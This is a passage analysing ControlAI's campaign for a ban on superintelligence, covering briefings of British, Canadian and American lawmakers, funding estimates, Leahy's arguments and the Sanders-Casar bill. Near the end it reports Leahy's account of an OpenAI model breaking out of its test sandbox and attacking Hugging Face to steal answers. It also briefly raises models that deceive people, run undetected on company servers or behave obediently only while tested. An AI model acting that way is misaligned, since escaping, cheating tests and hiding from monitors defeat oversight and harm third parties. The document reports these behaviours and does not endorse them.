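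ControlAI counts the results at each stage, so even a new employee can see whether a different approach works better. By April 2026 it had counted 21 public declarations by British lawmakers its staff had briefed. A declaration counts only if it mentions extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence, and the group considers time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons a failure. Miotti and colleagues expect countries to give up economic growth and military advantage under a ban, and think only governments that fear extinction will accept that.

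They believe the main obstacle is that nobody has told legislators about the danger. A critic in the discussion *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* thought this mistook a conflict of interests for a lack of information. Miotti and colleagues had argued that there is little conflict, because almost nobody wants to die. But interests conflict more over the risk of extinction than over extinction itself. If a company builds superintelligence and it goes well, the owners get most of the reward, while everyone shares the loss if it goes badly. The owners may therefore understand the danger and still want to continue.

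### What British lawmakers signed

| Date | UK lawmakers supporting the campaign |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0 |
| December 2025 | more than 100 |
| January 2026 | more than 110 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 |
| August 2026 | more than 125 |

California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* gives the December 2025 figure, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives the August one. Supporters include a former minister for AI and a former defence secretary.

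The statement they signed is milder than the campaign's aim. It says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but it doesn't ask for a ban. A signature therefore doesn't by itself show support for prohibition. Some of the 125 signatories do want a ban, including the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, who called for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence until people know how to contain it.

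lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, compared the campaign with eight others and rated it among the fastest in recent British politics. The assessment has a declared conflict of interest, because lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found. About three people did the parliamentary work, with no contacts to begin with. They gained supporters at a rate of about 94 a year, compared with 45 a year for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that also asked for support for a specific position.

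Those 125 supporters included 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 were split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, so about 46 of the 650 MPs had signed. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, but it had a sympathetic press and a cause that most voters already supported.

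About 48.5 percent of the lawmakers who weren't already supporters signed after a briefing. This is impressive for an unfamiliar subject, but lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email. ControlAI could measure its effect better by listing legislators willing to meet, briefing a random half first, and comparing what the two halves said about AI over the following months.

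The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

In September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban superintelligence. ControlAI had written it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). It was a private member's bill, meaning it came from an individual MP without the government's support. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explained that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

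Ministers have been much harder to reach. Between late 2024 and late 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. CARE (2025), a Christian charity, reported that when the campaign passed 100 supporters, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told journalists that existing rules already regulated AI and that its position had not changed.

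### Canada, the United States and a request for $50 million

ControlAI's only employee in Canada, who had no previous experience in policy, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. The Canadian statement asked signatories to support an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, with checks on whether countries comply, which is closer to the campaign's real aim. More than 30 lawmakers had signed it by August 2026.

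ControlAI also says its work led to hearings on AI in the Canadian Parliament. Leahy testified before the House of Commons ethics committee, and Miotti and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also testified at the hearings. Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (March 2026) lists Leahy separately from the group's own witnesses, so he probably testified before he changed jobs.

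Leahy was ControlAI's US Director by April. By then the group had personally briefed 18 members of Congress, about 3 percent of the total, and met staff from more than 90 congressional offices, with roughly one employee in the US for most of the previous five months. In July he supported the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the government shut down AI systems that threaten national security. In a statement released by Lieu's office, he called the bill a step in the right direction and said more was needed to address the risk of extinction.

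Miotti and colleagues wanted to do all this on a much larger scale. They estimated that $50 million a year would give them about a 10 percent chance of achieving an international ban, and $500 million about 30 percent. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months. It would also include $16 million for advertising, enough for around 1.8 billion views at a typical YouTube price of $9 per thousand.

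The probabilities in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* were, Miotti and colleagues admitted, mostly gut feeling. One reader asked why the higher figure was 30 percent and not 3 or 0.3. Miotti and colleagues listed six obstacles, including keeping a good culture as the organisation grows, making superintelligence one of the top ten political issues in several major countries, and getting China to join the ban or deterring it from outside. If the six were independent, each would need about a 68 percent chance of being overcome to give 10 percent overall (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). At 50 percent each, the total would be under 2 percent. For a donor who thinks extinction is likely, even 2 percent could justify the money, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. But it would fail if the chance were another thousand times smaller, and gut feeling can't reliably rule that out.

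### Why Leahy thinks no country can win

In an interview with Ashby (2026), *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, Leahy said that superintelligence is "an adversary", not a weapon or a tool. He argued that whichever country builds it first will be destroyed, so it makes no difference who wins the race. President Donald Trump took the opposite view on 22 September 2026, saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins and that the United States was well ahead of China.

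A government's choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose control. Suppose it values a safe victory at +100, a safe victory by its rival at −50, and a superintelligence nobody can control at −1,000, whoever built it. If it puts the chance of losing control at 20 percent, its options are worth:

- racing and winning: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120
- letting the rival win: 0.8 × (−50) − 0.2 × 1,000 = −240
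- a ban that everyone obeys: 0

This government should want a ban, but it shouldn't stop alone if its rival will continue. If the chance of losing control were 5 percent, racing would be worth +45 and the government would prefer to race. Leahy therefore has to persuade governments that the danger is large and offer them a way to stop together.

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour accordingly rejected both unregulated development and a national ban on new data centres. They wanted every country to prohibit superintelligence immediately, even if no other country did. But they would restrict its precursors, such as chips and today's models, only through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined. Members would inspect one another and could punish violators with export controls, sanctions or trade embargoes. Leahy and Alfour added that countries have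 a right to defend themselves against a state that pursues superintelligence, which implies that the two men would accept the use of force.

Leahy and Alfour thought a data centre ban would also fail for practical reasons. Companies could build abroad, use the data centres they already have, or improve their methods. They cited an estimate that a model equivalent to GPT-2, which may originally have cost $43,000 to train, can now be trained for about $73. Falling training costs are also a problem for their own plan, as they were for Miotti's cap on computing power.

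### The case against a "safe" superintelligence

Some researchers want to build a superintelligence that people can control, or one that cares about them. In *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned*, Leahy assumed for the sake of argument that one of them had a workable research plan. He objected that the researchers would learn how to build an uncontrolled superintelligence along the way, because a controlled one requires nearly everything an uncontrolled one does, plus a reliable method of control. Someone might then build the dangerous version by accident, leave the project to build it elsewhere, or work out how to build it from the published papers.

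One reader summed up the ways around this as complete secrecy, a technical approach that doesn't help anyone build unsafe AI, or a worldwide ban already in force. Conjecture had calculated that secrecy is fragile when it wrote its infohazard policy. Leahy concluded that the ban has to come first, and gave this as the reasoning behind proposals such as MAGIC, the single international laboratory that Miotti had helped to propose in 2023.

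A researcher at a leading AI company thought the world could survive an unsafe superintelligence if safe ones had far more computing power. Others replied that the unsafe one would probably come first and might run undetected on the company's own servers, where it would have plenty of computing power. They also doubted that attack and defence need equal resources, because helping someone release smallpox might take very little computing power. The researcher answered that the company was monitoring its internal systems and would expand the monitoring as those systems became more capable.

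Another commenter argued that control and ability go together, citing GPT-3.5, which was much more useful than GPT-3 largely because OpenAI had trained it to do what people wanted. Conjecture's founders had made much the same observation in 2022, as a reason to keep alignment research secret. Companies therefore have a commercial motive to make models obedient, but that obedience may not last in a system clever enough to tell when someone is testing it.

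### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the first American bill to ban superintelligence, which they introduced on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

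The Sanders bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would immediately pause work on other advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reported that "advanced" means trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is ten times the limit in Miotti's 2023 treaty, but about half of outside estimates for GPT-4. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules.

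After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. The department would watch for "superintelligence precursor characteristics", the bill's term for traits such as a system's ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

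ControlAI's role in this bill is less clear than in the British one. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the group pointed to its years of work on preventing superintelligence, and Miotti (2026) argued for a ban in the *TIME* article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention ControlAI.

The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had called for an enforceable agreement with China, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Unless both chambers pass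 it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Existing models, foreign enforcement and rivals

The summary of 3 September defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might count as AGI. If he was right, a ban using this definition would have covered Astra on the day of its release. The bill introduced three weeks later has a narrower definition, which covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. But "human performance" could mean that of the average adult or that of the best specialists, and a model could meet the first standard without meeting the second.

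A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It describes the danger much better, but officials can't test for it directly. They would have to rely on the precursor characteristics, and language models can already deceive people. Casar responded to worries about the bill's reach by saying it would not pause all AI, and he spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs. ControlAI's definition, AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, excludes today's models much more clearly, but officials might be unable to show that a system met it until it was too late.

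An American law can't stop a laboratory in another country, so the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use measures such as export controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while leaving current, safe applications available. Inspection is easier at the bill's threshold than at the lowest limit Miotti had proposed. At the rate given earlier for an Nvidia H100, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 chips 29 days, and that many chips are hard to hide. That advantage will shrink as training becomes more efficient.

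The pause is the part of the proposal most likely to help America's rivals. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He replied that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the concern that a pause would help China.

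ControlAI usually answers that restrictions should take effect only when enough countries have joined, but this pause would begin at once. Leahy and Alfour had called a national ban on new data centres unilateral disarmament, and their reasoning applies to the pause as well. Their argument does support the permanent ban, since a country that gives up an uncontrollable machine loses nothing it could have used. Someone could consistently support the permanent ban and want to make the pause conditional on China.

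The bill also carries a political risk for ControlAI, which describes its American work as strictly non-partisan. Sanders and Casar are leading progressives, and Sanders presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". Readers in the discussion *Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-TX) introduce* were mostly pleased that a ban had become a respectable proposal, though some worried that it would become a partisan issue. Concern about AI did cross party lines that month, when Sanders attended a conference on the subject alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

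### Who persuaded whom

The best evidence of ControlAI's influence comes from Britain, where lawmakers signed its statement after its briefings and an MP introduced a bill the group had written. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that by July 2026 politicians in London increasingly took the threat seriously, with the Labour peer Luciana Berger leading the effort through ControlAI. This is good evidence that a few people can put an unfamiliar subject on a parliament's agenda, but it doesn't show that the group changed government policy.

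In the United States, the shift has other explanations. Lieu had signed a statement about extinction from AI before ControlAI began briefing lawmakers. Sanders had reasons unrelated to ControlAI, because the heads of AI companies were themselves warning that they might lose control. Leahy told Ashby about an incident in which an OpenAI model, while taking a test, broke out of its isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. Some readers of the discussion about the bill thought this incident had shocked Sanders. ControlAI may well have helped Congress understand such events, but they would have alarmed people anyway.

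Other organisations were calling for similar measures. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, cited a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that more than 800 prominent people had signed. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that, on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for a slower pace and more coordination, but wanted practical measures.

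On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay applied only to Anthropic, which could end it whenever it chose. Leahy and Miotti had wanted AI companies to slow down since 2023, but there is no evidence that either influenced Amodei's decision.
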